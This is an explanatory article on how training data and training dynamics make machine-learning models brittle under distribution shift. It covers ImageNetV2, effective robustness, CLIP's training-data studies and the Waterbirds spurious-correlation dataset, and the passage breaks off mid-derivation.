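# How training data and training dynamics make AI models brittle under distribution shift

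## What distribution shift is and how brittleness is measured

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use. Developers usually estimate a model's quality on a held-out test set, a random portion of the collection that also supplied the training examples. A high score on that set supports predictions only about further examples from the same source, which are called in-distribution. Out-of-distribution (OOD) examples come from another source, such as a second hospital that stains tissue differently or satellite images from a later year. A model is brittle if its accuracy or good behaviour falls sharply when the input changes in a way that should matter little or not at all. Researchers have traced brittleness to the training data, to the course of training, and to models that are too small or too briefly trained,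 and these diagnoses call for different remedies.

A toy experiment shows the problem almost in isolation. Yudin (2026), in *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic*, trained a two-layer Transformer (a very small version of the network design behind today's language models) to add two numbers modulo 97, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 97. The input was text, split into single characters. Yudin trained the model on half of the 9,409 ordered pairs of numbers and tested it on the other half, so that it could not score well by memorising pairs. In the familiar format, it answered 96.8% of a sample of unseen pairs correctly. Yudin then put filler text in front of the expression, which moved it to the right without changing the sum, and average accuracy over seven starting positions was 14.9%. Most of that average came from position 0, the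 start of the text, where the model scored 99.0%. It scored 0.7% at position 8 and no more than 1.3% at later positions, while random guessing among 97 answers would score about 1%. On questions and commands in unfamiliar wording, also at varying positions, it scored 1.2%.

### Kinds of shift

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, defines distribution shift as any difference between the training and test distributions, and classifies shifts by which part changes. Under covariate shift, the probability distribution of the inputs, p(x), changes, while the relation between an input x and its correct answer y, p(y|x), stays the same. Yudin's filler text is a covariate shift, since 12 + 30 equals 42 wherever it appears in the text.

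Under concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes. Users might type the same expressions as before but now want the remainder after division by 89. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of an article that counts as local news for one newspaper and world news for another, depending on where the newspaper is. The old examples contain no information about the new rule, so it would be odd to call a model brittle for missing it.

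Proportions can change as well. In label shift, the frequency of each answer, p(y), changes while the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same. The proportions of any other subgroup of the data can change too. Suppose 95% of the arithmetic texts in training had the expression at the start and 5% had it at position 40. A model that handled only the first group would score about 95% on a test with the same proportions, but about 5% if users reversed them, even though both kinds of text appeared in training. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, because an average hides poor performance on a small subgroup.

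A change of proportions does the most damage when the training data contain a spurious correlation, or shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the answer in those data but not in general. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) give the example of a dataset in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. A classifier trained on it will probably rely in part on the background, and will become less accurate if the pattern reverses. They call this an in-support shift, because every photograph in the new data could have appeared in the training data. A shift from daytime to night-time photographs is out-of-support, because the lighting is new. The distinction matters for remedies because in-support failures come only from what the model learned from its training data, while out-of-support failures can also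 come from what the data never covered.

Yudin's first training set had no examples at position 8, and the fix was largely to add such missing positions to the training data. Training followed a position curriculum in which the expression began between positions 10 and 30 in the first third of training, between 10 and 50 in the second, and between 10 and 70 in the last. Four in ten texts used plain padding, four used natural-language wording, and two used both. Special markers enclosed the expression. Each pair of numbers appeared in four versions, and training penalized the model whenever its outputs for the four disagreed. With all these changes, the model scored 96.0% on the ordinary test, 73.7% across the shifted positions, and 80.5% on new wordings without the markers. With the curriculum, the four versions and the penalty, but no varied wording, it scored 71.7% on the shifted positions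 and 60.3% on the new wordings.

The results by position are more informative than those averages. The repaired model reached 96.7% to 99.3% at positions 16 to 64, but only 5.0% at position 0, where the earlier model had been almost perfect. The curriculum started at position 10, so the beginning of the text was now outside the training distribution. Yudin reasonably calls the low scores there expected. They also suggest that the model learned to handle a wider range of positions but did not learn to work equally well at any position. These results come from one tiny network and three random seeds, so the percentages should not be applied to large language models.

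### The ImageNet replication

For the arithmetic model, comparing accuracy before and after the change is enough to measure brittleness. Measuring it is harder with photographs, because nobody can state exactly how two collections of them differ. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether years of progress on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of labelled photographs, would carry over to a new test set made in the same way. They gathered images uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr during a similar period and paid online workers to select from them under the original instructions, producing a set of 10,000 new photographs known as ImageNetV2. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the network that began the deep-learning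 era in image recognition, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. In a parallel replication of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

The ranking of models hardly changed between the old and new test sets, and each point gained on the old ImageNet test came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one (1.7 for CIFAR-10). This is evidence against the suspicion that researchers had tuned their models to the old test set over the years, since later models' gains should then have shrunk or vanished on the new images. Recht and colleagues, who reported these results, concede that such tuning could still have lowered all models' scores on the new test by a roughly constant amount.

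Their preferred explanation is how the images were selected. They assembled three test sets from one pool of candidates, all correctly labelled, which differed in how often the workers had selected each image as a member of its class. On the set with an average selection rate of 73%, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test. It was 3.2 points lower at 85% and 2.1 points higher at 93%. Few users would recognise this detail of curation as a change, yet it moved accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the spread among all the post-AlexNet convolutional networks in the study.

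Just as striking was how regular the losses were. Recht and colleagues obtained the best fit after a probit transformation, which replaces an accuracy by Φ⁻¹ of that accuracy, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a single point means more: going from 98% to 99% halves the errors. They also offered a simple model of how a straight line could arise. Let the difficulty τ of the images follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², let each classifier have a single skill s, and let it classify an image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). Averaging over the images gives

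accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

On the probit scale, this is a linear function of s. Two test sets with different μ and σ give two such functions, and eliminating s gives a straight line relating the two accuracies. A harder second test set lowers the line. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation, but it shows that a tight line implies one number is enough to describe a classifier for this comparison. A classifier can leave the line only if the images that are difficult for it differ from those that are difficult for the others.

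### Effective robustness

Which of two models is the more robust, one that goes from 80% to 75% under a shift or one that goes from 90% to 76%? The second is more accurate on the shifted data and yet loses almost three times as much. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used this pair to argue that ordinary accuracy confounds the comparison, and proposed to subtract its influence. They fitted a line to standard models, on a logit scale (a close relative of the probit), and defined

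effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy),

where β is the shifted accuracy that the fitted line predicts. On the probit scale β(a) = Φ(m · Φ⁻¹(a) + c), with slope m and intercept c taken from the fit. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

In an invented example, the line has m = 1 and c = −0.6. For a model with 90% in-distribution accuracy, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28. Subtracting 0.6 leaves 0.68, and Φ(0.68) gives a predicted accuracy of about 75.2% under shift. The table adds two models derived from this one, one trained for longer on the same data and one trained on different data.

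| Invented model | In-distribution accuracy | Predicted by the line | Measured on shifted data | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0% | 75.2% | 75.2% | 0 |
| Longer training, same data | 95.0% | 85.2% | 85.2% | 0 |
| Different data | 90.0% | 75.2% | 79.0% | +3.8 points |

Longer training moved one model along the line, while different data raised the other above it. The longer-trained model is still the better choice to deploy against this shift, because it gets 85.2% of the shifted cases right. Effective robustness is therefore useful for studying causes but a poor guide to choosing a model. Taori and colleagues paired it with relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention causes. The two measures can have opposite signs. In their test on neighbouring video frames, models hardened against adversarial examples (inputs altered by tiny, deliberately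 chosen amounts) had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but ResNet-50 networks hardened in this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the changed frames than ordinary ResNet-50s.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that most techniques advertised as improving robustness did little against natural shifts. Robustness to artificial corruptions such as added noise was only weakly correlated with robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24). The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, but this raised effective robustness on new test sets such as ImageNetV2 by only 1.1 to 2.1 points in the notable cases. More data did not guarantee even a small gain, as one network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. When the researchers trained models on subsets of ImageNet, with as few as one thirty-second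 of the images per class, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change.

### How far the line holds

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the test to more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to Transformers, and to satellite images and wildlife photographs. On the probit scale, a straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variance in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% on the satellite images. On CIFAR-10, they separately varied the model's size, the optimiser's settings, the length of training and the share of the training set used (from 1% to 80%). Each change moved models up or down the same line.

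Their theoretical account suggests why. They take two classes of points with Gaussian noise and a shift that moves the class centres in a random direction. If a linear classifier depends only on the original data, it is independent of that direction, and in high dimensions its accuracies on the original and shifted data fall almost exactly on a probit line. Data from elsewhere may contain information about the direction, so a model that has used such data can lie above the line. The account covers only a stylised case, but it turns an intuition into an argument for why more work on the same examples should leave effective robustness unchanged. In the same theory, if the shift changes the shape of the noise as well as its size, the accuracies no longer follow the line, and ordinary regularisation (a penalty on large weights) can improve robustness without new data.

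The linear relationship between in-distribution and shifted accuracy does not always hold. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training set, Miller and colleagues found that models with the same 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%. The linear fit was also poor for CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, where it explained 44% of the variance, but it explained 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the images. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy training data together with nuisance features, which carry no real signal, can be enough to make the two accuracies negatively correlated. In that case, choosing the model with the best in-distribution accuracy means choosing a worse one for the shifted data.

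A single shifted test set also measures robustness at only one severity of shift, and a model that does well at that severity can do badly at a slightly higher one. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on handwritten digits, clean and with very light noise, then tested them as the noise increased in equal steps. The conventionally trained networks that did best at the fourth step scored 77.8% there, 47.7% at the fifth and 26.5% at the sixth. Accuracy also collapsed in a much larger network, ResNet-50, though later, with scores of 97.4%, 84.0% and 54.8% at the same three steps.

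### What more compute can do

Compute, the amount of calculation spent on training, can therefore help in two ways. It can move a model along the line, improving accuracy on both distributions, or lift it off the line, so that it does better on shifted data than its ordinary accuracy predicts. Disputes over whether larger models are more robust often confuse the two, and both sides may be reading the same plot correctly. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of gradually changing images, larger versions of one image model lost less accuracy under shift, but the number of parameters explained none of the improvement once the analysis held in-distribution accuracy constant.

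Scaling up usually also means training on more data from more sources, and whether this helps depends on the type of shift. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted a line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy under shift for 78 models trained only on ImageNet, then compared 55 models pretrained on other datasets against it. The largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs. On ImageNetV2, no pretrained model was more than 1.8 points above the line. On sketches of the same objects, which look unlike anything in ImageNet, some were substantially above it. The researchers' rule of thumb is that pretraining helps with unfamiliar inputs but does not correct for biases in the final training set.

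The most optimistic reading of the line for language models comes from Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They gave nine models questions from six datasets, each in 24 versions with paraphrases, stray characters and other changes that preserve the meaning, and counted how often a model gave the same answer to all 24. Task performance explained 92.4% of the variance in this consistency, and they conclude that robustness emerges without separate effort once models master a task. That may well hold for light rewording, to which they limit the claim. But the fit combines easy and hard datasets, so much of it may only reflect that easy questions stay easy when reworded. Models with nearly equal performance could still differ in consistency. On one reading-comprehension dataset, two related models scored one point apart, but the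 larger was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. Yudin's first model had also mastered its task in one format, but eight characters of filler were enough to make it fail. Yudin did not try a larger network or a longer training run, so the experiment doesn't show whether more compute alone would have helped.

### Terms for the training process

Developers train large models in stages. Pretraining is the long first stage, on broad data such as web text. Mid-training is a shorter stage on selected data, and fine-tuning is later training for a particular task or behaviour. In every stage, an optimiser adjusts the model's weights in small steps. The learning rate sets the size of those steps, and a learning-rate schedule sets how that rate changes over time, commonly decaying towards the end. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, so researchers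 can see when a property appeared or disappeared. The data mixture is the set of sources in the training data and the proportion of each, like Yudin's 40/40/20 split of text formats. Diversity is the number of different kinds of situation the data cover, as distinct from the number of examples.

A matched comparison holds one factor equal to isolate the effect of another. Effective robustness is a statistical version of this, since it compares models at equal in-distribution accuracy. Researchers can instead match compute, model size, the quantity of data or the training loss, and the choice can change the result. Yudin trained every model for 5,000 optimiser steps, so differences in the number of steps can't explain the improvement. But no run separated the curriculum from the four versions of each pair and the penalty for disagreement, so it is unknown how much of the jump from 14.9% to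 71.7% came from the varied positions alone.

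## CLIP: which training images made an image classifier robust

Alec Radford and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI introduced a model named CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained it on 400 million images from the web, each paired with its accompanying text, whereas earlier models had learned from images with class labels. CLIP was far more accurate under distribution shift than standard ImageNet models with the same ordinary accuracy.

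CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the other does the same for a text. Training proceeds in batches of image-text pairs. Let s_ij be the cosine similarity between the embedding of image i and that of text j, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The loss for image i is

loss_i = −log( exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ),

where τ is a scaling factor and the sum runs over all the texts in the batch. A mirror-image term compares each text with all the images. Researchers call this loss contrastive, because it falls when an image moves closer to its own text and further from the others. To classify a photograph, the user writes a prompt such as "a photo of a dog" for every class, and CLIP picks the class whose prompt is most similar to the photograph. This is zero-shot classification, which needs no labelled examples from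 ImageNet.

Zero-shot CLIP models shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP loses about 6 points on ImageNetV2, half the usual drop. However, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP improved on comparable standard models mainly under natural shifts, and generally did not on the benchmark's other tests.

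Radford and colleagues suggested that the jump occurred because a model that never trained on ImageNet cannot exploit correlations that hold only there. But the lack of ImageNet training also makes effective robustness harder to interpret, because the measure now compares accuracy on two test sets, neither of which comes from the training distribution. A CLIP model with unexpectedly high accuracy on sketches may be good at handling unfamiliar images, or it may have trained on many sketches.

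### Five candidate causes

CLIP differed from a standard ImageNet model in the size of its training set, the kinds of images in it, the use of language in training, the use of prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. Radford and colleagues had already found that architecture and model size did not affect the robustness of their CLIP models. Fang and colleagues set out to separate the effects of these five differences. Besides ImageNetV2, they tested on ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white drawings), ImageNet-R (paintings and other renditions), ObjectNet (objects photographed from odd angles against unusual backgrounds) and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them).

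To isolate the effect of language, the researchers needed images with both labels and captions. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so they traced 463,622 of its training images back to the site and recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that users had written. For 94% of the images, this text contained the name of the class. On this collection, ImageNet-Captions, they trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image network and an ordinary classifier with the same network. Both fell roughly on the same line, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Half a million captions may have been too few to teach a model much language, so they repeated the experiment starting from OpenAI's trained text network, which had already learned from 400 million captions. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

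The second experiment instead removed language from a dataset known to produce robust CLIP models. YFCC-15M contains 14.8 million captioned Flickr images. Fang and colleagues took an image network trained on those images without any text and, without using a language model, fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and its effective robustness was similar.

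Prompts and the contrastive loss did not explain CLIP's robustness either. In more than a hundred runs with different templates, class names and even random words around the class name, some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses had the same effect. Several contrastive methods applied to ImageNet images alone gave little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues ran no new experiment on training set size, relying instead on the earlier finding by Taori, Miller and their colleagues that training on a random subset lowers accuracy and leaves effective robustness unchanged.

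That leaves the training distribution, and the experiments support this conclusion well. The paper also credits the *diversity* of the distribution, which is harder to justify from two datasets, since ImageNet-Captions and YFCC differ in many other ways. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) compared more datasets and again found that models pretrained on ImageNet-Captions were not robust, while those pretrained on YFCC-15M or any of several other web collections were.

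It is less clear whether language contributes anything directly. Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on 2.4 million labelled images from four sources. Its accuracy under shift was comparable to that of a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million images. Among the accurate models they trained on the same data, classifiers were more robust than CLIP models. The task had only 100 classes, and their main measure was average accuracy on the shifted sets, so the result doesn't establish whether language improves effective robustness. It does show that a classifier can be robust on a task of that size without captions or hundreds of millions of images.

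### Mixing sources averages their robustness

If diversity were the cause, adding a second source of images should make the model more robust. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Quality Not Quantity* with six sources of image-text pairs: LAION and Conceptual Captions (both from web pages), RedCaps (from Reddit), YFCC, Shutterstock (a stock-photo site) and Wikipedia. They trained CLIP models with the same kind of image network on 5 to 15 million pairs from each source.

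None of the six training sources produced the most robust models on every test set. On ImageNetV2, all six produced equally robust models. Models trained on Shutterstock images did best on sketches, and those trained on RedCaps were the most robust on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, models trained on LAION, Conceptual Captions or Shutterstock did best.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained on a mixture of 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. The mixture's line fell between the lines for 15 million pairs from each source alone. Using all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same line as the half-sized mixture. When they varied the proportions while keeping the total at 15 million, the line moved smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, also gave results on the mixture's line, which lets developers forecast a mixture's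 robustness with little compute before training on it.

Their theory explains why this might happen. Each source has a direction θ in a high-dimensional space, and an example with label y = ±1 is the point yθ plus noise. A simple linear classifier trained on such data approximates θ. Test set k has its own direction θ_k and signal-to-noise ratio ρ_k. In high dimensions, the classifier's accuracy on it is

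accuracy_k = Φ( cos(θ_k, θ) · ρ_k · q ),

where Φ is again the normal distribution function, and q combines the amount of training data, its noise and the quality of the training algorithm. On the probit scale, the ratio of the accuracies on test sets 2 and 1 is therefore

slope = cos(θ_2, θ) ρ_2 / ( cos(θ_1, θ) ρ_1 ).

Because the factor q cancels, more data or a better algorithm moves a model along its line, and only a change in the source's direction θ changes the line's slope. Pooling two sources replaces θ with the average of their directions, weighted by the number of examples, and the new slope is a weighted average of the two original slopes. If one source gives a slope of 0.5 and another 0.8, models with 84% accuracy on the first test set would score about 69% and 79% on the second. A model trained on a mixture of the two sources, with the same accuracy on the first test set, would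 score somewhere between.

The mixture is less robust than the best single source for a given shift, but the best source differs from shift to shift, so a developer who does not know which shift to expect may still prefer a mixture. The finding is still evidence against diversity in the loose sense of drawing on many sources. Nguyen and colleagues advise testing each source separately and taking more from the better ones, and warn that sampling at random from everything available does not produce a better dataset.

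The same theory may explain why filtering can help. Keeping examples that agree with an already robust model shifts the direction of the remaining data towards that model's and improves the slope. LAION's creators did something similar by using a CLIP model to discard pairs whose image and text embeddings had a similarity below 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for LAION's quality, because they had not measured the slope for unfiltered web data.

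### Near-duplicates and whole domains

The web collections, unlike ImageNet, may have contained the test images or very similar ones. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found some evidence for this. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, which has some 400 million image-text pairs, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 69% of the sketches that had an almost identical image in the training data, but only 35% of those whose closest training images were least similar.

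To test whether such images were responsible, they first removed redundant images from LAION, which left about 200 million, and added ImageNet's training set. They measured the similarity between two images by the cosine of their embeddings in a separate CLIP model. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar, so that the reduced LAION was no closer to any test image than ImageNet was.

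Removing the close matches to ImageNet-Sketch deleted 8.3 million training images. A CLIP model trained on the remainder scored 44.8% on the sketches, compared with 50.2% without the deletions. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 68.3%. At that accuracy, the usual trend among ImageNet-trained models predicts about 14% on sketches, so the CLIP model still scored some 30 points higher than expected. A model trained without the close matches to any of six test sets, 12.4 million images in all, scored 44.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 67.9% on ImageNet-R, compared with 50.2% and 72.9% without deletions.

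They concluded that the scale and diversity of CLIP's training data led it to learn features that generalise better. They also noted a gap in the argument, because deleting training sketches that resembled a test sketch of a dog still left sketches of other animals. Removing a whole style would have required a classifier that could recognise it, and they doubted that anyone could fairly define where a style begins and ends.

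A year later, part of the same team built such a classifier for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Photographs with their fine textures intact counted as natural, and sketches, paintings or graphics with flat or simplified textures counted as renditions. The team tuned classifiers so that 98% of the images assigned to a domain were assigned correctly, which left many images unassigned. By this strict standard, at least 7.9% of the reduced LAION, or about 16 million images, were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the dataset from the 2023 study after all its deletions.

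They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images that the classifier had marked as natural, and on other sets of the same size. They also removed misplaced images from the standard test sets, which turned out to mix the two domains. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

| Training set (57 million images) | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
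| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained on the random sample. The second row is the cleaner comparison, since a random sample of LAION also contains many ambiguous images. The drop was about as large with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so there is no sign that more photographs would close the gap. However, OpenAI's training set had 400 million images, more than the experiment tested, so applying the result at that size is an extrapolation.

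The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible because the two studies removed different images. The 2023 study removed near-duplicates and other close matches but left millions of drawings and paintings, from which a model could still learn what sketches look like in general. The 2024 study removed nearly all of those drawings and paintings as well. Together, the results suggest that most of CLIP's accuracy on sketches comes from training on such images in general, and little of it from near-duplicates. Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". The 2024 result weakens the case for the 2023 team's more hopeful interpretation, that scale and diversity had taught CLIP to generalise to styles it had not seen.

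That conclusion applies better to renditions than to natural shifts. On ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2, models trained only on natural images had as much effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION, so CLIP's advantage on unusual photographs cannot come from drawings. It could come from the wider range of photographs on the web, but none of these experiments isolates which part of that range matters. Photographs also helped somewhat with renditions, since training sets with more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. At every training set size tested, mixtures with roughly equal numbers of photographs and renditions were among the best for the two domains together.

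### Leaving out one domain, or part of it

Removing every rendition at once can't show whether training on paintings and clip art helps a model recognize sketches. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, using smaller datasets whose contents they could control. They started from natural images, mainly ImageNet-Captions, and added images from DomainNet, which shows the same classes as clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles. They tested every model on the same images, which came from one domain and a fixed set of classes. Only a comparison model, included to give an upper bound, had seen those classes in that domain during training.

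When sketches were the test domain, a CLIP model trained on natural images alone scored 19.5%. Adding the four other domains, but no DomainNet sketches, raised this to 30.1%, while training that included sketches of the tested classes reached 44.3%. Adding other styles therefore closed a little over 40% of the gap between 19.5% and 44.3%. For clip art, training without the test domain gave 27.4%, against an upper bound of 36.6%. Variety of style therefore helps with a new style, which the 2024 experiment could not have shown. The benefit depends on which styles are in the mixture, since some added domains raised accuracy a lot and others slightly lowered it.

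Surprisingly, training on sketches of some classes did not help models recognise sketches of other classes. This is like training a model on photographs of cats and dogs and on sketches of cats, then testing it on sketches of dogs. Models trained on natural images and sketches of some classes scored 19.2% on sketches of the other classes, no better than with no sketches. When the training data also included the four other domains, the score was 28.1%, below the 30.1% of the model trained on none of DomainNet's sketches.

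Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was using a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows one of a few classes, the sketch style itself predicts those classes, and a model that relies on it will call a sketched dog a cat. They therefore replaced the sketches with ones from ImageNet-Sketch, showing only classes that were not possible answers in the test. Accuracy rose by 8 to 9 points, to 27.1% with natural images alone and to 36.9% with the other domains present. The swap also changed the source of the sketches, so it is not a perfect test of the shortcut, but the gains fit the explanation. A narrow sample of a new domain can teach a model a false association between the domain and the few classes in the sample.

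CLIP failed most clearly on doodles. When the training data included all the other domains and half the captions named the drawing style, CLIP correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% from classes it hadn't seen as doodles. Removing the style from the captions brought the final embeddings of doodles closer to those of other images, yet accuracy on the latter classes fell to 0.7%. The researchers compared the neurons that contributed most to each class in different domains. Doodles shared fewer of these neurons with the other styles, which suggests that the network processed them partly by a separate route. The comparison shows a correlation in one set of models, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

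These models learned from roughly half a million to 10 million images, far fewer than OpenAI used, but the results may explain the accuracy that remained after the 2023 deletions. LAION still contained sketches of many things, and CLIP may have combined what it learned from them with photographs of the tested classes. Kempf and colleagues propose this explanation but say it needs further testing. They also found that both CLIP and ordinary classifiers became more robust as the number of domains grew, though CLIP remained more robust. They think its richer captions may be the reason, which would give language a larger role than Fang and colleagues gave it.

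### Where quantity mattered more than diversity

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) present the main dissent on diversity in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*. They pretrained image networks on many versions of ImageNet and other collections, then fine-tuned each network on iWildCam, which contains about 130,000 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras showing 182 species. To test the networks under distribution shift, they used photographs from cameras in other places. They scored the networks by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and gives rare species the same weight as common ones.

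Networks pretrained on ImageNet lay on a higher line than networks trained on iWildCam alone, and the number of pretraining images had the largest effect on its height. With 5,000 images, pretraining made almost no difference to robustness, but 25,000 already gave a marked gain, and more images raised the line further. Most forms of diversity had no effect once the total was fixed:

- At 60,000 images, four times as many classes gave the same robustness as four times as many images per class, and the result was similar at 300,000.
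- Drawing each broad class from a third as many subclasses changed nothing.
- Pretraining on inanimate objects gave the same effective robustness as pretraining on animals, although the final task involved only animals.

Coarser labels reduced robustness, but networks pretrained with only five broad labels instead of 1,000 were still much more robust than networks without pretraining. With 150,000 pretraining images, synthetic photographs from the image generator Stable Diffusion improved robustness as much as real ones, but computer-generated fractals helped much less.

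These findings conflict less with the CLIP experiments than they first appear to. The study fine-tuned every network on wildlife photographs, so none had to recognise a kind of picture that was missing from its training. It also defined diversity as more classes or subclasses within a collection of photographs, whereas the studies of renditions added or removed whole styles. Adding pretraining data also stopped helping at some point. After fine-tuning on iWildCam, CLIP models pretrained on up to 400 million image-text pairs had no more effective robustness than networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, despite using up to about 300 times as much data.

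On iWildCam, the amount of pretraining data affects effective robustness, which contradicts the simpler claim that the amount of data never does. How widely this holds is uncertain. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that pretraining does not improve effective robustness on some other tasks, including one that uses satellite images, and they call the reason for the difference an open question.

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), found that scaling up reduced error on nearly every shifted test they tried. They pretrained networks on subsets of ImageNet-21K, a larger relative of ImageNet, and fine-tuned them on ImageNet. Going from 1 million images and 112,000 training steps to 13 million images and 1.12 million steps cut the error on shifted data by 20 to 30% in relative terms. A larger network cut it by a further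 5 to 20%. They did not compare models at equal ImageNet accuracy, so the gains could come from higher ImageNet accuracy, from robustness beyond what that accuracy predicts, or from both.

In their runs, whether longer training on the same number of images helped depended on the collection the images came from. On ImageNet-21K, training for 1.12 million steps gave lower accuracy than training for 457,000 unless the network had all 13 million images, probably because it overfitted the smaller subsets. On subsets of JFT, another large image collection, the longer training often helped even with 1 million or 5 million images.

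## Waterbirds: spurious correlations in the training set and what removes them

CLIP models did badly on sketches when their training data contained almost none. A model can also fail on a kind of image it trained on, if such images were rare and a shortcut worked for most of the others. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset to study this failure in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs, pasted them onto new backgrounds, and trained networks to tell waterbirds such as gulls and pelicans from landbirds.

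In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds against a forest, while the rest appear against the opposite background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The proportions imply roughly 180 landbirds on water, 1,060 waterbirds on water and 3,490 landbirds on land. The test set splits each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure. To calculate average accuracy on the original distribution, the researchers weighted each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set.

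A pretrained ResNet-50, fine-tuned by ordinary training to minimise the average loss over all the examples, classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On test images its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. Similar gaps appeared on two other datasets. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to tell blond hair from dark hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images showed blond men. Accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group. On MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and a model can guess "contradicts" from words such as "never". Accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% in the worst group.

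### Why training settles on the background

On the training set, a classifier that used only the background would score 95% on average and 0% in the worst group. One that recognised the birds could score 100% on both. Since the background is the poorer predictor even on the training set, its advantage must come from how training proceeds.

For a task with two answers, the usual loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is positive if the model favours the correct answer and grows with its confidence. The strength with which the example pulls on the model's output is

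1 / (1 + e^m).

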